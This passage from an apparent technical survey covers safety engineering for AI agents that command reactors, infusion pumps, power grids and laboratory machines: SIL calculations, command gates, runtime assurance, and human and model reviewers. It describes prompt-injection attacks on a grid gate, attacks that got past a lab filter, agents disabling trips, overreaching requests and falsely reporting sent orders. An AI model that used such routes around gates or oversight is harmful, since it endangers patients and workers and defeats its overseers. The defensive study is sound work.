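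Under the standard, safety functions are a second line of defence. Designers should first remove the danger, then add guards and protective devices, and finally tell users about the remaining risk. The chlorine pump that is too small to deliver a toxic dose is an example of the first step. Its safety does not depend on a protective function that could fail, and an agent cannot increase its capacity.

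*AI at work* (2021) describes how more specific standards build on IEC 61508, including IEC 61511 for the process industries. ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, such as the circuit that stops a press when someone opens its guard. It grades these parts by performance level, from a to e, instead of by SIL. In the stronger designs it defines, no single fault may disable the protection.

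IEC 61508 has two numerical scales for SILs, one for functions that have to act at most once a year and one for functions that have to act more often or work continuously.

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure when needed | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
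| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

To claim a SIL, engineers must meet the numerical target and also follow the standards' requirements for specifying, designing and testing the safety function. The target covers random failures, such as a valve that seizes, whose rate engineers can estimate from experience with similar parts. The other requirements address design mistakes, which have no comparable failure rate because they produce the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise.

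### A layer-of-protection calculation

Layer-of-protection analysis estimates how reliable a safety function must be. The analyst estimates how often a dangerous event starts, then multiplies that frequency by each independent protection layer's probability of failing to stop it.

Take the reactor that may burst if it loses cooling. Suppose the owner will tolerate 5 bursts per million years of operation, and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100. An operator makes ten changes a day to the coolant flow, or 3,650 a year, and 1 in 36,500 starts a dangerous loss of cooling. That gives 0.1 dangerous events a year. The automatic trip may then fail with a probability of at most

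0.000005 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.005

This is in the SIL 2 band.

Now suppose an agent takes over and adjusts the flow 1,000 times a day. It is exactly as careful as the operator, with 1 dangerous change in 36,500, but it now starts ten events a year. The same formula gives

0.000005 ÷ (10 × 0.01) = 0.00005

This falls in the SIL 4 band. The required reliability has risen a hundredfold although the error rate per command hasn't changed. A vendor's claim that its agent makes no more mistakes than a person is therefore not enough to justify keeping the existing trip.

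The second result is not a valid SIL 4 requirement, however, because ten demands a year put the trip in high-demand mode. A trip's valve can seize without anyone noticing until the next test or the next emergency. For a simple trip with one sensor and one valve, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly

*PFD* ≈ *λT*/2

where *λ* is the rate of hidden dangerous faults and *T* is the time between tests. With one such fault every 100 years and a test every year, the result is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.005, just enough for the plant run by the operator.

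With ten demands a year, a demand exposes about nine in ten hidden faults before a test does. Only 0.01 faults occur a year, and each can cause only one failed response if staff repair the trip afterwards. The simple formula gives 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 failures of the trip a year, which is too high because it counts the same fault several times.

In high-demand mode, the engineer instead limits how often the trip develops a dangerous fault. To meet the owner's target, the limit is 0.000005 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0005 dangerous faults a year, or about 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ an hour. This is a SIL 3 requirement, 20 times stricter than the existing trip can meet.

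Reducing the number of demands on the trip may be cheaper than building a better one. The owner could remove the agent's access to the coolant flow, or program the ordinary controller to reject any flow below a safe minimum. Under IEC 61511, engineers can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for a protection layer in the ordinary control system, so even with that minimum in place, the calculation would allow for one dangerous event a year.

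All of this assumes the layers fail independently. If two layers each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are unrelated, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. If 5% of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, such as a common gauge or power supply, both fail together about 6 times in 10,000.

An agent that can alter a layer is a shared cause of a worse kind. A mistaken or hijacked agent could reduce the coolant flow and raise the trip temperature during the same task. The analyst should give the trip no credit in that case, which means assuming that it always fails:

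| Who sets the flow | Dangerous events a year | Events a year that get past the trip | Bursts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
| Agent that cannot alter the trip | 10 | 0.009 | 0.00009 |
| Agent that can alter the trip | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Agent that can alter the trip and isolate the relief valve | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows assume that an agent with access to the trip disables it every time it makes a mistake. This is deliberately pessimistic, but nobody has good data on how often an agent would do so, and any probability below 1 would be a guess. The Triton intruders had this kind of access to a plant's safety controllers.

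Leveson and Turner's warning about AECL's figures also applies here. The least certain input is the agent's error rate, which may change when the supplier updates the model or an attacker finds a way to steer it. An analyst can test how much the conclusion depends on that rate. In high-demand mode, doubling the agent's errors from ten to twenty a year raises the number of events that get past an independent trip by only about 6%, because most hidden faults in the trip already meet a demand before the next test can find them. But the trip would act twice as often, which would wear out its parts faster and interrupt production more.

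### AI in and around safety functions

The older standards give little guidance on whether AI may be part of a safety function. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) cites two tables in the software part of IEC 61508 that list AI as not recommended at SIL 2 or above. The concerns include whether engineers can predict, understand and test what the software will do. However, the table entry is for AI used to correct faults, so it does not directly address a language model that operates a plant.

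ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a model that decides when to trip a reactor.
- AI that controls equipment while a safety function without AI protects people from it.
- AI that helps engineers design or develop a safety function.

An agent that adjusts a reactor's coolant flow falls under the second use if the reactor's trip is conventional. If the agent also writes the trip's program, the third use applies too, and the owner has to consider whether one misunderstanding could affect both the coolant control and the trip.

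ISO/IEC (2024) then classifies each application by how close the AI is to the safety function. The examples in this table are illustrative:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make the function's decisions automatically | A model decides when to trip the reactor |
| A2 | In the safety system, without making those decisions | A model warns that a trip valve is closing more slowly |
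| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A model writes the logic that trips the reactor |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that makes no automated decisions | A model helps write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An agent's flow changes make the trip act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation and control to have no effect on it | An agent drafts maintenance reports on an isolated computer |

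A separate scale describes how well engineers can assess the technology. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing, and no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently for Class III. A simple formula whose values an engineer chose by hand may belong to Class I, while ISO/IEC expects deep-learning models to fall more often into Class II or III. At Level D, engineers can apply existing standards whatever the class. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may continue to learn during operation, rather than only during development.

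Under these categories, an agent outside the safety system can still affect safety. Level C includes AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and the reactor agent raised it from 0.1 to ten a year. To move the agent to Level D, the owner would have to disconnect it from the trip and also prevent its commands from causing demands on the trip, for example by setting a minimum coolant flow that the agent cannot change. If the agent stays at Level C and its model belongs to Class III, the report gives no accepted way to show that the risk is low enough.

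The boundary between Levels C and D can be hard to draw. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship is refuelling, so that operators can act early. If the gas reaches a flammable concentration, a conventional shutdown system closes the valves regardless of the AI.

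Flehmig and colleagues assign their AI to Level D because it is not part of the shutdown. But the AI is meant to help operators avoid needing the shutdown, and lowering the demand rate in this way resembles ISO/IEC's example of Level C. The shutdown will still work if the AI fails, but both use the same sensor readings, so a faulty sensor could give both wrong readings. The researchers tested the AI's forecasts on data from a laboratory channel, so the claim that the shutdown is independent is based on the design, not on results from a working ship.

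TR 5469 also describes three ways to build a system around an AI component. A conventional backup can take over when a monitor detects a problem. A supervisor can restrict the AI to a set of safe actions. Several AI components can also produce answers for a voting system to compare. Egawa and Mariani present voting as the approach when neither a backup nor safe limits are available. The components should differ in their training data, development teams, hardware or sensors. Three copies of one language model would give little protection, because the same misleading text could cause all three to fail.

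The report contains no requirements, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body, says Part 1 will cover requirements for the same three uses. These requirements are meant to work alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body, describes Part 2 as guidance and says AI specialists and functional safety specialists are writing the series together. Part 3 will contain examples.

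TS 22440 is not yet finished. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft. Manufacturers can use the drafts to prepare, but cannot claim to meet the specification until it is published. Until then, the safest choice is a conventional safety function that the agent cannot reach, which fits CISA's warning against letting language models make safety decisions.

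### Pumps that accept another maker's commands

In medicine, a limit inside the pump can serve as an independent trip. Many hospital pumps have soft limits, which a nurse can override after a warning, and hard limits, which a nurse cannot override. If a pump applies its hard limit to every rate it receives, an agent with a valid credential cannot exceed it either. As with the reactor's trip, the limit does not count as independent protection if the agent can edit the drug library that contains it.

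US rules for some pumps already assume that the commands may come from another company's software. FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) covers pumps designed to receive and carry out drug-delivery commands from outside devices. The FDA created the category in 2019 for Tandem's t:slim X2 insulin pump. Manufacturers must meet special controls, which are requirements for a particular type of device:

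| Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| Secure pairing with outside devices | Commands from an unknown device |
| Safe operation when incoming data are outside the specified bounds | A faulty or malicious controller that sends impossible values |
| Safe treatment when the connection fails or returns, for example by going back to a preset rate | A controller that stops responding |
| A record of drug deliveries, commands, confirmations, alarms and connections | A dosing error that investigators cannot trace to the pump or the controller |

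FDA requires the manufacturer to test how the system handles commands issued and malfunctions that occur while the connection is down. As with other fallback modes, the manufacturer should also test what happens when the connection works but the pump refuses the controller's commands.

Pairing, like any identity check, cannot verify that a command is right for the patient. The special controls also do not set a maximum dose. The pump's labelling must describe its minimum and maximum rates and single doses, but the numbers depend on the pump and its configuration. A maximum that suits a large adult may also be dangerous for a child.

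A companion rule, FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), covers the software that calculates the doses. An insulin controller may command only pumps cleared under the pump rule, unless the FDA decides that another pump is suitable. The controller must also take its glucose readings from approved types of sensor. An agent that calculated insulin doses and sent them to a pump would fit the rule's description of a controller, so its maker would have to provide clinical data. A hospital could not meet that requirement by giving the agent a narrow permission. Ordinary hospital infusion pumps fall under a different classification, so these two rules do not cover every pump an agent might reach.

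The rules allow a controller and a pump to be separate but do not require it. An FDA clearance reproduced by Innolitics describes Medtronic's SmartGuard, a dosing algorithm that runs within the pump's own firmware. This removes the wireless link between the algorithm and the pump, along with the faults and attacks that could affect it. But a firmware fault might then affect both the calculated dose and the check on it. A manufacturer could reduce this risk with a separate processor that measures the motor's movement and cuts the motor's power if too much insulin flows.

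FDA (2014) recommends that infusion pump manufacturers submit safety information as a safety assurance case. Manufacturers could use that case to show which dose limits still work when the dosing software fails, and who can change those limits.

### Harm inside the permitted range

A fixed pump limit cannot stop a normal dose from going to the wrong patient. This is a serious objection to relying on pump limits, because a wrong-patient order is usually the right order for another patient. Suppose a ward sets a morphine limit that allows 99.9% of correct orders. If an agent sends some of those orders to the wrong pumps, the limit will also allow about 99.9% of the misdirected ones. Lowering the limit enough to block half of the misdirected orders would also block half of the correct ones.

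A limit can still reduce the harm from an error that it does not detect. Suppose a syringe contains 50 mg of morphine and the pump cannot deliver more than 3 mg an hour. If a nurse finds the error after half an hour, the patient has received at most 1.5 mg. Without the limit, the pump might have emptied the syringe. A limit on the total over several hours would also stop an agent from giving many small doses that are each within the range. A smaller syringe would cap the total even if the pump's software failed.

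Hospitals can also set limits for each patient. If a pharmacist sets a lower maximum for a frail patient, the pump can reject a rate that would be normal for another patient. These limits depend on the bedside wristband scan, and they cause more wrongful refusals because a patient's needs can change faster than staff update the limit.

A safeguard can also respond to the danger itself. The opioid pump described earlier pauses when the patient's oxygen level falls, whether or not the dose was meant for someone else. The Therac-25's single-pulse circuit works similarly but measures the beam rather than the patient. In a plant, a fitter working on a pipe can padlock the valve that feeds it. The valve then stays closed until the fitter removes the lock, even if an agent sends a normal command to open it.

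These protections work only when a device can detect the danger in time or a person can physically block it. With some drug errors, neither is possible. A patient with a penicillin allergy may react within minutes to a normal dose, and stopping the pump does not remove the drug already in the blood. The damage from a chemotherapy drug may not appear for days. For such drugs, staff or software must compare the order with the right patient's records before the pump starts.

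## Checking each command before it is carried out

A command gate is a component outside the agent that must approve each proposed command before it reaches the equipment. For a pump, the gate would compare the order with the patient's records before the pump starts. AuthGuard-R and the excavator gateway are both command gates.

### The steps of a gate

Suppose an agent is allowed to open the inlet valve of the tank described earlier. The tank's level rises 5 percentage points a minute while the valve is open. An interlock closes the valve at 90%, and the plant's operators want the gate to keep the level at or below 85% so that the interlock rarely has to act. The agent asks to open the valve for four minutes.

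| Step | What the gate does | In the tank example |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted format | Accepts only listed commands with valid arguments | "Open inlet valve, tank 3, 4 minutes" is a listed command |
| Identity and scope | Checks that the agent may give this command to this equipment | The agent's token is current and covers tank 3 |
| Fresh state | Reads the equipment's condition from its instruments | The level was 75% two seconds ago |
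| Predicted effect | Calculates what the command would do | 75 + 4 × 5 = 95% |
| Decision | Compares the result with the safety constraints | 95% is above 85%, so the gate refuses |
| Fallback | Puts the equipment in a safe state, or keeps it there | The valve stays closed and the operator gets a message |
| Record | Stores the request, state, prediction and decision | Investigators can later see why the valve stayed closed |

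The restricted format makes the later steps possible. A gate can predict the effect of a command to open a valve for four minutes, but if the agent sent a program, the gate would first have to work out which commands the program would issue.

The gate must read the level from the instrument, since a misled agent could pass on a false one. It also needs a rule for old readings. If another pipe can fill the tank at the same rate, a minute-old reading may be 5 points too low. The gate can reject such a reading or add 5 points before calculating.

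Instead of refusing the command, the gate could shorten the opening to two minutes, which would bring the level to 85%. It would then have to report the change to the agent, which would otherwise plan its next step around a fuller tank. When the gate refuses, keeping the valve closed is safe for the tank, but other equipment needs the phase-by-phase responses described earlier.

A gate that checks only current measurements can miss harm that builds up over several commands. Two morphine doses ten minutes apart may each look safe given the patient's oxygen level, because the first has not taken full effect when the agent requests the second. The gate also needs a record of recent doses.

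Some of the facts a gate needs may be in other organizations' systems. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that the agent collect these facts as signed evidence. In the paper's prescribing example, the agent declares its intended action, and the gate issues a random identifier for that request. The agent then contacts three independent services, which check the patient's record, drug interactions and the prescriber's licence. Each service signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot alter the answer or reuse it for another prescription. The gate verifies the signatures and refuses the request unless every condition of a fixed rule is met. It adds the decision to a log in which changing one record would invalidate the later ones.

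A signed statement can still be false, because the signature proves only who made it. The expiry time shortens the gap between check and action but does not eliminate it. A gate also enforces whatever rule it receives, even an incomplete one. The sample rule in the paper covers interactions, the licence and the patient's age but not the dose, so on its own it would allow ten times the intended amount. The design can also require a verified dose calculation, but someone has to add that requirement.

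### Conditions for a guarantee

A gate can guarantee that a command is safe only under these conditions:

- Every command passes through the gate. A PLC that accepts commands from any device on its network leaves a route around it.
- The gate's information about the equipment or patient is correct, and remains correct until the command takes effect.
- The model predicts every relevant effect accurately enough.
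- The written constraints cover every way in which the command could cause harm.

Engineers can look for other routes to the equipment by trying to reach it from elsewhere on the network, and they can measure how far an instrument drifts. Whether the model is adequate depends on the process. Simple arithmetic gives the level in a tank, but patients respond differently to an opioid, so a clinical gate needs wider margins. Nobody can prove that the list of constraints is complete, because it contains only the hazards that the analysts thought of.

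### Earlier work on runtime assurance

Before language models, control engineers faced a similar problem with controllers too complex to verify. They developed runtime assurance, which checks a controller's behaviour while it operates. Simplex, one of its main designs, pairs the complex controller with a simpler, verified one. A decision module watches the system and switches to the verified controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates Simplex to about 20 years before its publication.

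*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one way to time the switch from the complex controller to the verified one. The decision module switches at once if it predicts that, after one more control interval under the complex controller, the verified controller could no longer keep the system safe. The guarantee depends on both the module and the verified controller running correctly in every cycle. Unlike a gate that can only refuse commands, Simplex always has a safe alternative ready.

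Another method adjusts the command gradually instead of switching controllers, a difference that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains. It often uses a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* sets how quickly the system may approach the edge. For the tank, let *h* be 85 minus the level and *α* be 0.5 per minute. At 75%, the level may rise by 5 points a minute, so the valve can open fully. At 81%, it may rise by only 2 points a minute, so the filter limits the flow to 40% of its maximum. At 85%, it may not rise at all.

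*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies two drawbacks of these filters. They can chatter, switching rapidly between commands, and they must solve an optimization problem while the equipment is running. The filters also need a command that can vary by degrees. A circuit breaker is either open or closed, so its gate must accept or refuse the whole command.

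### TwinGridShield

Rafy built TwinGridShield as a gate for electricity grids. The agent has no credentials for the equipment and can propose only four kinds of action: changing a generator's output, opening a line, disconnecting some of the load, or doing nothing. The gate applies the proposed action to a mathematical copy of the grid and calculates the resulting flows:

*p* = *A*ᵀ*BAθ* and *f* = *BAθ*

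Here *θ* contains the voltage angles at the grid's junctions, or buses. *A* shows which lines connect which buses, and *B* contains each line's susceptance, a measure of how readily it carries power. The results are *p*, the power entering at each bus, and *f*, the flow on each line. This is the DC power-flow approximation, which leaves out voltage limits and reactive power.

The predicted state must belong to a safe set, *S*. To belong to it, the grid must remain in one piece, every line and generator must stay within its limits, and the disconnected load must not exceed set budgets, including one for critical customers. The release rule is

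*G*(*x*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is well formed and *F*(*x*, *a*) ∈ *S*; otherwise 0

where *x* is the current state, *a* is the proposed action and *F* predicts the next state. The gate releases the command only if *G* is 1. Otherwise it leaves the grid unchanged, lists the violated limits, and refers the case to an operator or a separately certified controller.

Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside *S* if every command passes through the gate, the equipment executes only released commands, and *F* is exact. This follows because the gate releases a command only if the predicted state is in *S*, and an exact prediction matches the real outcome. Whether the guarantee is useful in practice depends on these assumptions.

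He tested the gate on the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard test grid with five generators and 20 lines. The standard case lacks suitable line ratings, so he set each one at 1.35 times the line's normal flow or 25 MW, whichever was higher. Each of the 1,000 trials used different loads and one proposed action, and half represented an attack.

A random source, not a language model, generated the proposals. Rafy set it to choose an unsafe action with probability 0.84 under attack and 0.06 otherwise. It produced 421 unsafe proposals in the 500 attacked trials (84.2%). This rate reflects his setting, not how often a language model would follow an injected instruction.

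| Check | Unsafe commands released in 500 attacked trials | Unsafe commands released in 500 ordinary trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 421 | 40 |
| Command format | 421 | 40 |
| Text filter | 210 | 40 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 | 0 |

The format check stopped none of the unsafe proposals because they were all well formed. The text filter looked for visible signs of injection, so it missed disguised instructions and those hidden in retrieved procedures. It also missed all 40 unsafe proposals in the ordinary trials, which involved no attack. TwinGridShield refused all 461 unsafe proposals, 330 of them because a line would have exceeded its rating and 66 because part of the grid would have been cut off. It took a median of 0.18 milliseconds and blocked no safe proposal in the ordinary trials.

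The absence of unsafe releases shows only that the software followed its own rule. Rafy used the same power-flow model, grid state, ratings and limits to label each proposal as safe or unsafe and to decide whether to release it, so the gate's decisions could have differed from the labels only through a programming error. He gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.76% for the unsafe release rate. More trials would have narrowed the interval without providing any more information about a real grid.

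The more informative test, as Rafy says, gave the gate wrong information. In one version, the real load at each bus differed from the gate's figure by a random amount, up to a stated percentage. In the other, every line's real rating was lower than the gate's figure.

| Size of error | Unsafe commands accepted with wrong loads | Unsafe commands accepted with overstated line ratings |
|---|---|---|
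| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Load errors at different buses partly cancelled out, but the rating errors were all in the same dangerous direction. Many lines had a rating of 1.35 times their normal flow, and a 20% cut reduced that to only 1.08 times. With the cut, the grid was already outside its limits before any command in 159 of the 1,000 trials, which Rafy excluded.

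The figures 5.63% and 30.09% are the shares of unsafe proposals that the gate accepted, not certified probabilities of failure. They depend on which actions the random source proposed and do not show how often a real agent would propose an unsafe one. Rafy chose the ratings and the sizes of the errors instead of measuring them on a working grid. The model also leaves out cascading failures and harmful sequences of commands. Although 5.63% falls within the numerical band for SIL 1, the experiment provides none of the other evidence that a SIL claim needs.

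A utility could allow for overstated ratings by having the gate use lower ones. If it lowered them by 20% on this grid, the gate would block the overloads it missed in the second test. But many lines have only 8% headroom, so the gate would also refuse many commands that are safe when the original ratings are correct.

### Two gates on laboratory equipment

Two research groups have connected agents to real machines through software that limits what the agents can do. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, used equipment at Duke University that holds ions in an electric trap and manipulates them with lasers. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the control programs. Every call to the equipment needed a token tied to the exact contents of that call. For an ordinary program, a filter screened the code for forbidden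 operations and ran it in a simulator, then compared each simulated hardware command with limits for that device. Sensitive actions needed a token from a person.

In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write recipes for a sputtering machine, which builds up thin layers of material inside a vacuum chamber. The recipes alternated layers of ruthenium and carbon. The agent's access key gave it the authority to run recipes, the middle of three levels. The level below allowed reading the machine's state, and the level above allowed commanding devices directly. The control software checked every call against the key and applied the same interlocks to the agent as to an operator at the control panel.

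| | Trapped-ion filter | Sputtering machine |
|---|---|---|
| What it enforces | Limits on each simulated hardware command, with a token for each call | The authority level of the agent's key, and the shared interlocks |
| What it leaves to people | Setting the limits, approving sensitive actions, cancelling old approvals when a limit changes | Limits on power increases, layer thickness and run time; approving new materials; loading the sample |
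| What the researchers tested | 1,932 scripts and about 250 other tests, many of them attacks | Normal operation, with four scored mirrors |
| What they have not tested | Long unattended operation | Deliberate attempts to defeat the controls |

Wang and colleagues attacked their own filter on a second system, at the University of Maryland, using live control hardware but no trapped ions. The filter rejected every intended action that exceeded a configured limit and approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts. Some attacks still succeeded because the code screen missed some forms of a forbidden operation or the simulator did not reproduce every feature of the devices. A separate tool could also run a file before the filter had reviewed it, which violates the condition that every command must pass through the filter.

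The simulator follows only one possible result of each measurement, so the filter cannot guarantee the safety of a program whose next command depends on what it measures. If an operator tightens a limit, a script that passed earlier can also still run until somebody cancels its stored approval. Wang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how the filter handles devices missing from the configuration. In one passage it blocks the script and asks a person, while in another it lets the command through unchecked. A laboratory that adopts the design should test which happens.

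The sputtering machine's problems came from ordinary use. One recipe ran to the end with no sample in the holder because the machine had no sensor to detect one. In another run, the power supplies delivered no voltage, but the agent could not detect that the process had failed to start because a power-supply reading was out of date. Before the runs on the real machine, Penkov had found the argon and nitrogen valve labels swapped in its configuration file. The safety software could not have detected the error because it relied on the same file.

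A recipe can pass every check and still give a bad result. The first two scored mirrors had a layer period, the combined thickness of one ruthenium and one carbon layer, about 20% above the target. After X-ray measurements and two corrections by the agent, the difference fell to 0.79%. This manufacturing fault injured nobody, but a check with no model of the patient would similarly let through a well-formed order for the wrong dose.

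The machine also shows why engineers have to test the fallback. When a fault paused a recipe, no valve closed and the gas kept flowing, because nobody had defined a safe holding state. An abort took about 30 seconds to shut the machine down, although the agent received a successful reply almost at once. A request for a person's attention should never delay a safe shutdown, but if the recipe had opened a dialog box for the operator, the shutdown could stall until somebody dismissed it.

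Penkov founded and owns the company that sells the control software, so he has an interest in its success. The paper discloses this and lists 16 defects found during the chamber runs, including seven in the control software, its configuration or a site recipe. It does not claim that the controls would resist an attacker.

### Approval by people

Many agent platforms pause before a risky action and ask a person to approve it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity have both identified approval fatigue as a core weakness of this method. People who see many prompts begin to approve them without scrutiny.

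The reactor agent described earlier changes the coolant flow 1,000 times a day. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each change would need more than eight hours a day to check them all. If 1 change in 36,500 is dangerous, the reviewer would see one about every five weeks, after approving tens of thousands of harmless ones.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a reviewer to approve more actions can make a system less safe. A reviewer can read five requests a day carefully, but may approve a malicious one out of habit when there are five hundred. The argument is convincing as long as the few requests that reach the reviewer include the dangerous ones. A gate can help by refusing clear violations, releasing routine commands and referring only uncertain cases to the reviewer.

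Reviewers miss overreach even when they have few actions to check, so fatigue isn't the only problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent that proposed 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Those who reviewed every action still let through about 40% of the unrequested ones.

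Another group set rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting files, and let through about 60%. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. A person approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. These participants were not trained operators, and some may have been happy for the agent to do more than they had asked, so the percentages may not apply to a hospital or a plant.

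Prompts often leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. It attributes 80 reports to users who had switched on automatic approval and 31 to prompts that showed a command without its effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, a plant operator shown only "write 42 to the flow setpoint" has little basis for approving or rejecting the command. A prompt that used the gate's prediction could state that the coolant flow will fall by 30% and that the reactor will reach its trip temperature in 12 minutes.

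Hospitals have long experience with warnings that people can dismiss. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals whose software produced about 4.4 million drug alerts. Staff overrode 95% of them, and for 37.7% nobody recorded a reason. On the inpatient wards, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered.

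However, an override can be the right decision. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had screened out many unimportant drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts, and the researchers judged 68% of 496 sampled overrides appropriate. The other overrides exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so it may not represent other clinicians' overrides. The two studies covered different kinds of alert, so comparing their results cannot establish how much the screening helped.

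An agent's recommendation can also weaken the reviewer's own judgement, because people tend to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence, which is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

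The researchers supplied the suggestions in that experiment, which were wrong more often than a hospital would accept from a real system. *Black Box Warning* cites a separate study of automated heart-tracing interpretations. Clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. A hospital could reduce the effect by asking a pharmacist to work out the expected dose before seeing the agent's proposal, though this takes longer than approving the proposal directly.

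The review must also fit within the process safety time, so it is not feasible for each movement of a robot arm. Little direct evidence exists on how long operators take to judge an agent's command, so a plant would need to time its own staff, including how long they take to notice and understand the request.

### Review by other models

A second model can review commands faster than a person and doesn't get tired. Ghafouri tested this kind of review on clinical orders. She made 416 copies of 193 correct runs on MedAgentBench, the simulated record system, and inserted one known error into each copy. Six models with published weights then judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

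A reviewer that flags everything will catch every error, so Ghafouri measured how often the error itself changed the verdict:

Δ = (*b*₁₀ − *b*₀₁) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *b*₁₀ is the number in which the model flagged only the faulty run, and *b*₀₁ is the number in which it flagged only the correct one. The score is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one that cannot tell the two runs apart.

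When the models had only the agent's final answer, they scored about 0 and flagged 56% of the correct runs. Many errors left the answer unchanged, so the models could not detect them, just as a judge cannot tell a safe command from an unsafe one without the light curtain's state. When the models had the agent's actions, its reasoning and the record system's replies, their average score rose to 0.75 and false alarms fell to 6%. The agent's reasoning did not improve the overall score and lowered the score for wrongly reported clinical values by 0.18, so a reviewer may do better without it.

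Ghafouri also compared the models with a program that applied fixed rules and could consult the full patient record:

| Inserted error | Number | Caught by the rule checker | Average for the six models | Caught by a majority of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
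| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Clinical value misreported | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Order reported but never sent | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The rule checker and the majority vote together caught 97%, because each found errors that the other missed. Adding more models helped much less, because the models tended to miss the same errors. The best single model had a Δ of 0.81, and the six combined reached about 0.85. Medical training did not help. MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five models missed none.

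The 97% figure is weak evidence about false alarms. Ghafouri accepted a run as correct only if it passed the rule checker, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any of those runs. In a hospital, it might reject legitimate orders that the people who wrote its rules did not anticipate.

Even a small false-alarm rate matters when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculated that only a quarter of the best model's warnings would be genuine if 1% of runs were faulty, compared with 63% if 5% were faulty. At the 1% rate, staff would soon have a reason to dismiss the warnings, as they do with drug alerts.

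The models also judged complete runs, including the final answer, whereas a gate has to approve or block an order before it goes out, when some of that evidence does not yet exist. For example, an agent can falsely report that it sent an order only after the gate has acted. The errors came one at a time in short, simulated tasks, and no clinician reviewed the harm levels Ghafouri assigned them. Stronger models may do better, but a hospital would still have to test them on its own kinds of orders.

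### When approval adds protection

A reviewer adds protection by catching dangerous commands that the other checks miss, in time to stop them. To do this, the reviewer needs information that did not come from the agent, such as the kidney results a pharmacist looks up or what a nurse sees at the bedside. The reviewer must also be free to refuse, and the approval must apply to the exact command that the equipment later executes. The trapped-ion laboratory asks a person to approve switching off the field that holds the ions. This decision suits a person because it is rare, its result is well understood, and waiting does little harm.

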